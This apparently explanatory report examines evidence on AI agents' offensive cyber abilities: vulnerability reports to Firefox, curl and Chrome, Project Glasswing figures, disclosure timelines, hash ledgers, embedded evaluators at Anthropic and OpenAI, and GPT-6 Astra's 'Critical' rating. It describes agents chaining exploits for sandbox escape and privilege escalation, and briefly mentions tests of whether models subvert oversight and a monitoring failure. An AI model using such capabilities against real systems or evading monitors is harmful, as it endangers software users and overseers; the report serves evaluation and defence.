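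The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The operator used simple prompts that required almost no cybersecurity knowledge and mainly dealt with programs that had stopped responding. Both the models and the way people used them had changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. But it does show that a trial of chatbots can quickly become outdated once agents can carry out the whole task.

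Agents working alone do not always do well. *Beyond Automation (2026)* paired 40 people, mainly by penetration-testing experience, and gave one randomly chosen member of each pair access to Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. An agent on its own failed to gain a foothold on any internal machine, and the researchers concluded that, in their set-up, going deeper into the network was still difficult without people. In a capture-the-flag puzzle the agent knows what to look for, whereas in a penetration test it must choose among many possible targets. Results also depend on the model, so DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's failure is little evidence about how GPT-6.2 Astra would do.

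A national agency needs to know about both uplift, which affects how many people can carry out an attack, and independent ability, which affects how many attacks one person can run at once. Sperisen and colleagues add that AI may be helping defenders, which tests of attack alone don't measure. They recommend tests with defenders who can detect and counter the agent, although such tests cost more and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

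## Confirmed reports in software people use

Benchmarks and trials measure how well an agent does on targets that researchers chose. A software maintainer mostly cares about one program and can check a report about it directly. If the file attached to the report crashes the current version, the program has a flaw, whatever the model scores on CyberGym. Even a model with a high score can be wrong in its next report.

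In Mozilla's early experiments, models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read risky code and listed suspected flaws, but with too many false alarms to be practical. Mozilla's engineers later came to rely on AI reports. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change to agents that build and run a test case for each suspected flaw and dismiss the ones they can't reproduce.

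### What a usable report contains

In an invented example, a good report on the image reader would name version 4.2, the current release, as affected and include a 60-byte picture that triggers the flaw every time. It would rate the severity as medium, explaining that an attacker might learn private data from the program's memory but that the finder had not managed to run unauthorised code. Ideally, the finder would add a patch that checks the header against the file's length, after confirming that the patched program no longer crashes on the picture and still passes its own tests.

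Each item saves the maintainer some work. The version number shows whether an update has already fixed the flaw, and the picture spares them hours of trying to reproduce the crash. The consequence shows that the flaw is a vulnerability and not just an ordinary bug, and an honest severity rating helps them decide what to fix first.

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a program and software library for transferring data with an estimated 30 billion installations. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, he writes that AI-written reports often include good inputs for triggering the bug, which used to be hard for reporters to produce. He finds the reports far too long, often hundreds of lines with the same explanation repeated, and would like each to open with a short summary written by a person. He also says that AI models are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, and that human reporters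 are too. Some of the suggested patches have been almost exactly right, but more often the maintainers had to write the fix.

### The cost of triage

Suppose a project receives 100 reports and a maintainer needs an hour to check each one. The checking takes 100 hours whether the reports are good or bad, so the cost per real flaw depends on how many are real:

hours per real flaw = hours spent on all reports / number of real flaws

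Triage takes 5 hours per real flaw if 20 of the reports are real, and about 67 minutes if 90 are. Better reports make triage much more worthwhile, but they leave more flaws to repair. If each repair takes four hours, triage and repair together take 180 hours in the first case and 460 in the second.

An hour per report is a reasonable round figure for triage. According to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026), Google's Chrome team says that triaging one report used to take 5 to 30 minutes or more, and the team now uses AI and fixed rules for part of the work. Volunteers on a smaller project may take longer. Mozilla points out that the burden falls unevenly, because anyone can easily prompt a model to find a "problem", but the maintainers have to investigate it.

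### Firefox

After fixing the flaws that Anthropic reported in February 2026, Mozilla built its own harness on top of its fuzzing systems. Many virtual machines work in parallel, each searching one file for a flaw. Mozilla also had to connect the search to its usual process for removing duplicates, triaging bugs and releasing fixes. It considers this connection as necessary as the model.

Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed a total of 423 security bugs that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code.

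SecurityWeek at first doubted that most of the 271 bugs were serious, because Mozilla's advisory credited only three CVE numbers to Claude. The later breakdown by severity resolves this doubt. Mozilla had grouped the bugs its own staff found under three other CVE numbers, which covered 154, 55 and 107 bugs. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each bug, so its CVE count can jump without any change in the number of flaws. They warn against using CVE counts alone to measure security, since companies don't have to assign CVE numbers to flaws they discover themselves.

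Mozilla rates a flaw "high" when a sanitizer reports certain kinds of memory error, even if nobody has built an exploit. It assumes that an attacker could exploit any of these errors with enough effort, so its engineers can spend their time fixing more bugs instead of proving that each one is exploitable. Several of the flaws Mozilla has described are sandbox escapes, which are useful only to an attacker who has already taken over the process that displays a web page. The count of 180 high-rated flaws therefore overstates the number of ways to break into Firefox.

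OpenAI says its model has since found more flaws. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that the company also sent Mozilla suggested fixes, and that Mozilla had begun distributing updates by early November.

### curl

In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) describes how his blog posts about AI reports moved from complaints about "AI slop", to the closing of curl's bug bounty, to what he calls "high quality chaos" since about March 2026. Made-up reports have almost disappeared. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the share of reports that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to about 15 or 16% by April.

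That share is still low because most accurate reports describe bugs with no real effect on security. Stenberg's posts allow a comparison of several batches:

| Batch in 2026 | Reports or findings | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| All reports in one week of April | 7 | 1 |
| Mythos Preview scan, May | 5 | 1 |
| Trail of Bits with OpenAI, June | 22 | 1 at the time of writing |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 |

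The April week comes from Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, and the June batch comes from Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits produced the June batch in a week. It included issues of various kinds, so nobody had claimed that all 22 were vulnerabilities. Even the maintainers are sometimes unsure whether an issue is a vulnerability. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, describes confirming one on a Friday afternoon and then deciding that it was only a bug.

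The May scan covered 178,000 lines of curl's code, and the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three concerned behaviour that curl's documentation already describes. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview had been "primarily marketing", though he limited this judgement to one scan of one program. He also wrote that AI tools are much better at finding flaws than older code analysers. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl, which left fewer easy flaws for Mythos Preview to find.

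In September, Luna Tong at Anthropic used the company's new OSS Scanner to find a flaw in curl. The maintainers confirmed it within hours, rated its severity high and brought the next release forward by two weeks. They had given only two other flaws that rating since 2021, according to Stenberg (2026) in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. He praised the report and its working demonstration but judged a successful attack very unlikely in practice.

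The scanner's next results were much less impressive. On 5 November Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, rating one medium and 44 low. The maintainers accepted five, all as low. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs, and found that one suggested patch would have created the flaw it was supposed to fix. So 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified real problems, but only five (11%) identified what the maintainers considered vulnerabilities. Part of that gap exists because the maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg says curl may reconsider taking part if the findings remain this trivial.

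The high accuracy of reports has not made life easier for curl's maintainers. In May, Stenberg said they were receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (quoted in Willison, 2026). The team refused all vulnerability reports throughout July, which Stenberg considered one of its best decisions in a long while. Since 26 October, it has also required researchers to submit low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more people can help. Stenberg reports that curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by late autumn.

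### Big Sleep and Chrome

Big Sleep is an AI agent from Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's security research group. Its first publicised discovery was a flaw in the database program SQLite. Google said this was the first time an AI agent had found an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software. ITPro notes that other AI tools had already found other kinds of flaw. In 2025 Big Sleep found another SQLite flaw. The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* reports Google's claim that only attackers knew about this flaw and might soon use it. The claim suggests that one well-timed report can be more useful than a long list, but it rests on intelligence that outsiders can't examine.

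Google published its first list of 20 Big Sleep findings in August 2025. All had the same priority for fixing, but their possible impact ranged from low to high, according to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*. Çelebi (2025) writes in *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection* that the agent found and reproduced each flaw by itself, and that people checked the results before Google reported them.

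In 2026 Google extended the work with a harness that uses its Gemini models to search all of Chrome. SecurityWeek reports that Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Google credits AI with the increase, although the total includes bugs found by other means. Google has an unusual advantage because it owns both the agent and the browser, so it can triage and fix what it finds without waiting for volunteers.

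### Project Glasswing

Anthropic has no such control over the programs it searches in Project Glasswing. Since April 2026 the project has given selected partners access to Mythos Preview for use on their own software, while Anthropic scans open-source projects itself. Claude first lists candidate flaws. One of six outside security firms then reproduces a candidate, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainer, unless Anthropic sends the finding directly.

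Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the number of candidates in May, and a message on the mailing list of Openwall (2026) preserves the other May totals. The November figures come from the public dashboard of Anthropic (2026):

| Open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

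The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from about 6% to 12%. Anthropic blames the low share on a shortage of people to check and repair flaws, and says some maintainers asked it to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier found something "fishy" in the May figures and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked for trust. The experience of curl suggests that both overload and weak findings help explain why so few flaws are patched. When Stenberg wrote about the November batch, eleven of its problems were still waiting for a fix, and most of the batch had little to do with security.

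The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates by November and judged 6,009 of them, or 94.2%, to be valid. This rate is closer in meaning to curl's 91% than to its 11%, because a finding can count as valid even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainer will not fix it, for example because the faulty code is normally out of an attacker's reach. The rate doesn't apply to the 3,225 of the 5,087 reports (63%) that Anthropic sent without the firms' check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. It also doesn't apply to the 31,590 candidates that the firms have not reviewed, since the firms review the apparently serious ones first.

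### Whether many confirmed reports prove high capability

As evidence of how well a model finds flaws, a long list of confirmed reports has two advantages over a benchmark score. The model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about, and the maintainers who confirm the reports have little reason to overstate the model's ability. But the list records only successes, so it is incomplete evidence.

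A count of confirmed reports doesn't show how many attempts it took to find the flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found new flaws in far more programs with 30 trials than with one, so a longer list may only reflect a longer search. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* notes that Mythos Preview found more than twelve times as many Firefox flaws as Opus 4.6 had found for an earlier release. Mozilla says it also "dramatically improved" its techniques, so the model wasn't the only change. Its account doesn't give the number of runs or their cost. The flaws are dangerous however many attempts it took to find them, since maintainers still have to fix them and a patient attacker would tolerate the failures. But without the number of attempts, nobody can work out a success rate or fairly compare two models.

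People also help to choose what gets searched and what gets reported. Mozilla uses human judgement and automatic signals to direct its agents to particular files. The security company AISLE has found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, and Stenberg credits both its AI tools and the skilled people behind them. Removing false reports makes an agent look more precise than it is, but the agent still had to find the correct ones. Choosing promising files helps with the search itself, so the resulting list of vulnerabilities is evidence of how well the people and the agent perform together.

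Easy targets are a more serious worry in a project that scans more than 1,000 programs, because few experts may ever have examined some of them. OpenSSL, an encryption library used across the internet, is a harder target. AISLE's system found all twelve of the zero-days that OpenSSL announced in January 2026, according to a company post that Schneier (2026) quotes with approval in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*. Firefox and Chrome are also hard targets. The 81 flaws from OpenAI arrived more than six months after Mozilla's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the remaining defects "finite" and suggested that defenders can find them all.

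Conversely, a short list of findings does not show that a model is weak. In May, the one flaw Mythos Preview found in curl looked like either a poor result or a sign that curl was nearly clean. But curl's running totals imply that 49 new vulnerabilities, including that one, were published from June to October. Some may have been in newer code, but probably not all, so one scan is evidently a poor guide to how many flaws are left.

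Duplicates also inflate the count. In November, Anthropic lowered its totals of reported and acknowledged flaws after discovering that many of its reports described the same bugs (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). Other duplicates arise when someone else has already reported the flaw. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, describes an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had reported and helped to fix well before Anthropic reported it. A second discovery doesn't make users safer, but it can be evidence of the agent's ability if the two searches were independent. If the fix was already public, the agent may have learned of the flaw from it.

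The severity figures need the largest correction. Reviewers confirmed the rating for 62.4% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical by May. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared published findings that had ratings from both Claude and the maintainer. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical. The maintainers rated 51.3% that way, so about half were serious even by their ratings. Maintainers can be wrong too, and projects use different scales, as Mozilla's cautious ratings show, but maintainers know how people use their software, which often determines whether a flaw matters.

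The confirmed reports are good evidence that current AI systems, directed by people, can find serious flaws in well-examined software, but they are a poor guide to how often a model succeeds or which of two models is better. Holley's comment that Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found is consistent with this, because 271 bugs for one release is still far more than Mozilla's people had found before.

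### Disclosing a flaw found during a test

When an evaluation uncovers a zero-day, testers use coordinated disclosure, in which they privately tell the maintainers and give them time to fix it before publishing the details.

If an agent under test crashed the current image reader, the testers would first repeat the crash on the newest version and check whether anyone had already reported it. They would then send the maintainers a private report. They would also have to keep the transcript of the run private, because it contains the image that triggers the crash. After the maintainers release a patch, testers usually wait longer before publishing technical details, so that users have time to install it.

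By convention, finders publish a flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. Anthropic's current policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, shortens these periods for flaws reported from 1 January 2027. Anthropic aims to share details after 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest, or once a patch is out. It may allow 14 more days if the maintainer is making progress. The target is seven days for a flaw that attackers are already using. Full technical details generally follow 30 days after the patch. Anthropic also promises to agree on a manageable pace before sending one project a large batch of reports, and generally to accept the maintainer's view of a flaw's severity.

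Shorter deadlines give attackers less time to find the same flaw, but they put more pressure on maintainers who are already behind. The curl project now handles lesser flaws in public, which removes most of the secrecy. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time, but argues that the team has no better way to cope. Mozilla normally keeps bug reports private for several months after a fix, but in May it released 12 of them early so that others could judge the quality of the AI findings.

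### Proving that a secret report exists

Outsiders can't tell whether a secret report exists, but the finder can publish a cryptographic hash of it and use that to prove later that it did. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same document always gives the same string, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string, or to find a second document with the same string.

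Anthropic keeps a public ledger of such hashes, using a function called SHA-3-512:

published string = SHA-3-512(report)

For each finding, Anthropic writes a file in a fixed format that lists the project, the location and description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings and a hash of the triggering input. At first, Anthropic publishes only a hash of the whole file. When the disclosure period ends, it releases the file so that anyone can compute the hash and compare. A match shows that Anthropic has not changed the report since it published the hash, including the description of the flaw and Claude's original severity rating.

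A hash doesn't show that the flaw is real, because a mistaken report also produces a valid hash. The date beside each hash comes from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day the hash went online, so outsiders can rely only on the publication date. Garrity noted that Anthropic had updated the ledger in just two large batches by the time he wrote. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the hash stays in the ledger but the report remains secret.

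Garrity was still able to use this record to check Anthropic's claims. About five months into Glasswing, he counted 202 findings marked as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, and questioned Anthropic's high rate of valid findings. These counts are weaker evidence against that rate than they seem, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when an edit to the report gives it a new hash. His stronger point was that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws at the time, more than twice as many as the ledger. He also identified 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

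Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra gives readers much less information. It omits the technical details of the zero-days the model found in testing, because the flaws may still be present in systems people use. This protects those users, but the assessment doesn't even name the affected database or mobile device. Until Irregular or the affected developers publish more, outsiders can't reproduce the flaws, check whether someone had already reported them, or judge their severity for themselves.

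## Who runs the test and what is published

Readers who can't check Irregular's zero-day findings have to decide how far to trust the company, often by asking whether it is independent. Independence is easier to judge as five separate questions: who pays, who chooses the tests, who has access to the model, who can block or edit publication, and who can repeat the work.

A tester can be independent in one respect but not in another. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has agreed to review some of OpenAI's safety tests without a fee. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A paid consultant who could publish everything would be less financially independent than Transluce but would have more control over publication.

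### Developers, contractors, academics and government

A developer that tests its own model controls all five answers. OpenAI chose the 20 flaws in its private V8 test, ran the models and decided which results to release, and outsiders can't rerun the test. But a developer also has the best access, because it can test unreleased models with the safeguards off and let them run for days. Its results are easier to believe when they go against its interests, as OpenAI's warning about its own inflated ExploitBench scores did. A developer can also invite a check afterwards, as Anthropic did by giving the ExploitBench team all its transcripts.

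Irregular used its own challenges to assess GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI did not write the tasks. Irregular says it "worked with OpenAI" and praises the company's commitment to testing, but doesn't say who paid for the work or whether OpenAI could edit the text. This omission doesn't make the scores wrong. Irregular also reported that Astra failed against fully hardened targets, which doesn't fit well with OpenAI's own account of the model. OpenAI evidently did not remove every inconvenient finding, but readers can't tell whether it asked for other changes.

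ExploitGym's academic researchers chose their own tasks and published the failures of every company's models, but they depended on the companies for access. GPT-5.5 scored zero until OpenAI switched off its filters. Anthropic helped run its own models, and only a Claude judge checked those runs. ExploitGym's strongest point is that it has been repeated, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both run it on newer models. A university without special permission could repeat the method but probably not the highest scores.

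AISI is part of the British government and has no model or security product to sell. It designed the Zero Energy network with SpecterOps and chose what counted as success. Nobody else has the network, so for now only AISI can repeat the test. AISI also needed a pre-release copy of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, which only OpenAI could supply.

All these testers therefore rely on the developer for access to the strongest models. A tester that needs the developer's goodwill for its next assessment has some reason to soften its criticism in this one, even if the developer isn't paying it.

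### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to give some outsiders much closer access. Both had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for six staff of METR, the nonprofit that had also investigated the July incident. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave them company equipment and workspace but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their reports.

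In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's announcement describe their terms, which are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
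|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Company's power over the report | Can require some redactions | Can request redactions of confidential information | Can request redactions; bars results on internal-only models |
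| Subject | Risk assessments | Whether models subvert oversight | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce warns that its own access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme, which OpenAI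 started voluntarily, but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise.

Access to employees matters because they know which tests went badly and which questions an outsider hasn't thought to ask. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. This rule keeps careless remarks from being published as findings, but it also gives OpenAI some control over claims that a dissenting employee would make and the company would not. Apollo's main protection is that it can report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

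#### Redaction and delay

The formal terms of a review agreement do not reliably predict how much a company will redact. METR produced *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but Anthropic redacted nothing. Under newer terms, Anthropic could no longer veto METR's work, but it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

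The likely explanation is that the later evaluators had seen internal evidence, while Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from a report that Anthropic had written. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

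The companies also approved which non-public information METR could disclose in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Apollo's terms with OpenAI rule out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce can disclose whether restrictions significantly affected its conclusions, and it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is a useful check on the company, but it does little to help a bank's security team that sees only the redacted version.

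OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. For cyber findings, coordinated disclosure often makes a delay reasonable. But a delay can keep a result from the public until after the model's release, too late to influence the decision to release it. Readers can judge a delay better if the tester later says how long it lasted and why.

#### Who pays the evaluators

Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and workspace. AI companies also give METR access to models and free tokens. For large tests, this support is worth a lot of money, so a tester that takes no fee may still depend on it.

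By Anthropic's own criteria, independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better, but the conflict of interest remains. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it may benefit if its findings reassure them.

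Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role differs from a public auditor's. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

#### Whether the arrangements cover cyber testing

The four initial assessments at OpenAI cover alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend, and the safeguards around them. None measures how well a model finds or exploits vulnerabilities. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run and has provisionally agreed to test the company's monitoring. The monitoring test could help show whether OpenAI can now run a cyber test safely, since poor monitoring contributed to the July incident.

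METR has broader access at Anthropic, but its November assessment measured how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic says the work with Accenture includes attacking models to find their weaknesses, which could extend to cyber abilities.

OpenAI coordinated external assessments of GPT-5 that included offensive cybersecurity. It describes such work as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods. Irregular's assessment of Astra continued this practice, but readers don't know who paid for it or who could edit it. The embedded assessors, by contrast, have published detailed terms for alignment work.

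### The "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. The published evidence mainly concerns one of the two conditions described earlier: the model's ability to write working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human intervention.

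OpenAI combined public benchmarks, private benchmarks and expert-led assessments. The benchmark results it highlighted, from ExploitBench and the private V8 test, cover a single JavaScript engine, so neither shows that Astra can defeat a whole hardened system. The expert-led assessments come much closer to the definition. Astra linked several exploits against a hardened browser to escape the sandbox and run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

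These results are serious, but one browser and one operating system may not count as "many" critical systems. OpenAI may have tested others without describing them. The requirement of no human intervention is also open to interpretation. In the earlier browser assessment, experts corrected the test set-up but did not supply the attack, so the result seems to meet the requirement's intent. OpenAI's summary uses a looser phrase, "without a person guiding each step".

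Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which is the main published evidence to the contrary. The two companies may have meant different things by "hardened", or given Astra different amounts of time. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because OpenAI has not published enough detail about the targets for others to repeat its assessments, and Irregular has withheld its technical details.

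A safety rating may not need as much evidence as a scientific claim. Rating Astra too high would place needless restrictions on some customers, but rating it too low might give criminals a tool that finds zero-days in well-protected software. OpenAI was right to act before it had proof that would satisfy a sceptic, and it had already begun to prepare when it thought Astra might reach the threshold.

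The rating required stronger safeguards during development and before launch, but it did not stop the release. OpenAI delayed parts of development and the launch while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, with wider access to follow through a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's published V8 results reflect that access, not the default product. OpenAI then judged that its own product's safeguards were good enough, a decision that matters more to the public than the rating.

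OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran much of the testing, assigned the rating and approved the release. It had a commercial reason to avoid a label that restricts sales, but the label also advertises an exceptionally capable model, so it's unclear which rating would have been better for its business. AISI's support for the rating of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came only on 1 December, after OpenAI had released both.

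### Government advice and classified tests

The NCSC responded to Zero Energy with advice to the whole country on the day AISI published the results. In a post that Constantin quotes, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". That surprise is itself a reason for urgency, because if government testers misjudged how long their hardest network would last, a company that updates its defences every few years may also have misjudged how secure it is.

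A hospital can't rerun Zero Energy, so in practice it relies on the NCSC to have interpreted the result correctly. The NCSC was well placed to do this because it had helped review the range's security architecture. But that involvement also means it isn't a fully independent check on AISI, as does the fact that both belong to the British government. A second opinion from outside that government would be more useful than another from within it.

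The advice also needs less evidence to justify it than the rating does, because better defences are worthwhile whatever GPT-6.2 Astra can do. Officials would need stronger evidence to ban a model or withdraw a product from sale, because doing so would be harmful if the test result were wrong.

The United States chose a more secret approach. Agencies had to set up a classified benchmarking process by 1 August 2026. Constantin cites a Financial Times report from July that the standards might arrive that week. The public knows little more than that the process was due and would be classified. Without the tasks, pass marks and results, outsiders can't tell whether the process is sound or whether a given model did well.

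Officials can still use such results to decide which systems to protect first. The tests can include flaws in military or power systems that would be unsafe to include in a public benchmark. But a bank can't use a classified score until an agency turns it into advice, and the bank then has to accept that advice without seeing the evidence. The NCSC's advice at least came with a public report, in which readers could find the disabled protections and the faulty router.

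### Public tests and secret ones

Supporters of secret tests can point out that public ones quickly become too easy. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that his firm's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 his team considered those tests "useless". Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing, so Slater has an interest in showing that its agents are good, but the saturation of Cybench and CyberGym supports his claim. Secrecy also prevents criminals from getting working attacks, which matters more in cybersecurity than in most fields.

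Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues the opposite about the risk that humanity loses control of AI. She says the science of assessing this risk is too young for evaluators to simply certify that a company is right. Companies rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and the field has no settled methods of measurement. If evaluators publish only verdicts, other researchers can't learn from the evidence or develop standards.

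Her argument applies only partly to cyber tests, because some of their claims are easy to check. A second tester can confirm that an exploit retrieves the secret value, even without knowing how the first tester reached a broader judgement. Her argument applies much better to the step from a score to a conclusion such as "Critical", where people must decide what counts as hardened and how many systems are enough. Readers could scrutinise that reasoning without seeing any exploits.

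Anthropic says it does not share everything about its safety work because some information could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Which reason applies affects how long to keep something secret. A zero-day usually becomes safer to describe once users have the update, but a trade secret may stay sensitive for years, and only its owner decides when it no longer needs to be secret. Testers who redact a report could help readers by stating why they withheld information.

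Publishing test results has little value if nobody can use them. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stresses that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Six people with full access to a company may find more than a thousand readers of its system card would, but their finding is much stronger if another team can reproduce it.

#### CVE-Bench

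Testers can publish their method but keep the solutions private. CVE-Bench, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, does this. According to Steel.dev's *CVE-Bench*, the code is open source, but the developers keep their reference exploits private to prevent contamination. The benchmark has 40 critical web application flaws from a public US database. Each task has one version that gives the agent information about the flaw and another that gives it none, which the developers call "zero-day". That label is slightly misleading because the flaws are public, though the agent still has to find them itself.

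The grader checks whether the agent has caused one of several kinds of harm, such as changing the database, logging in as an administrator or making the server unavailable. It works without the reference exploits, so the developers can keep them off the web, where models could learn them, and still let anyone run the test and inspect the grader.

Public code also lets others find mistakes like the server-overloading shortcut that CAISI found in its own version. The developers have kept revising the grader. In January 2026, version 2.1.0 replaced one kind of harm, uploading an arbitrary file, with another, running unauthorised code.

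Keeping the solutions private has limits. All the flaws have public CVE numbers, so somebody else may have published an exploit that works just as well. Agents that pass also produce new solutions, which become public when testers release full transcripts. Outsiders who can't see the reference exploits must also trust the developers' claim that every task is solvable.

Even when a benchmark is open, scores are easily quoted without their conditions. For CVE-Bench, Steel.dev lists about 50 tasks and a top score of about 47% for OpenAI's o3, but its description of the benchmark gives 40 tasks and a best result of 13% from the original paper. On 40 tasks, those scores would mean about 19 successes and 5. The difference could reflect a stronger model, a different version, extra hints or an error. Readers can at least download the CVE-Bench tasks, count them and run an agent, which nobody outside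 government can do with a classified test.

### The Cyber Weapon Index

The consulting firm Booz Allen published a ranking of AI models, the Cyber Weapon Index, alongside its own security product. The firm chose the tests, ran them and set the scoring. The security writer Adrian Sanabria examined the index soon after its release.

*There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) describes the index's two parts. In the first, models look for vulnerabilities in compiled programs without the source code. The easy version uses a fairly small program with planted flaws. The hard version uses a much larger program with no planted flaws, so even Booz Allen doesn't know what vulnerabilities it contains. In the second part, models attack a simulated company network made up mainly of Windows machines, and they earn more points the closer they get to full administrative control.

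He likes several things about the design. Real attacks are usually simpler than capture-the-flag puzzles, because criminals want money rather than a challenge. He considers administrative control a fair goal, even though attackers may not care about it for its own sake, because most companies that suffer a break-in run simple Microsoft networks like the one in the test.

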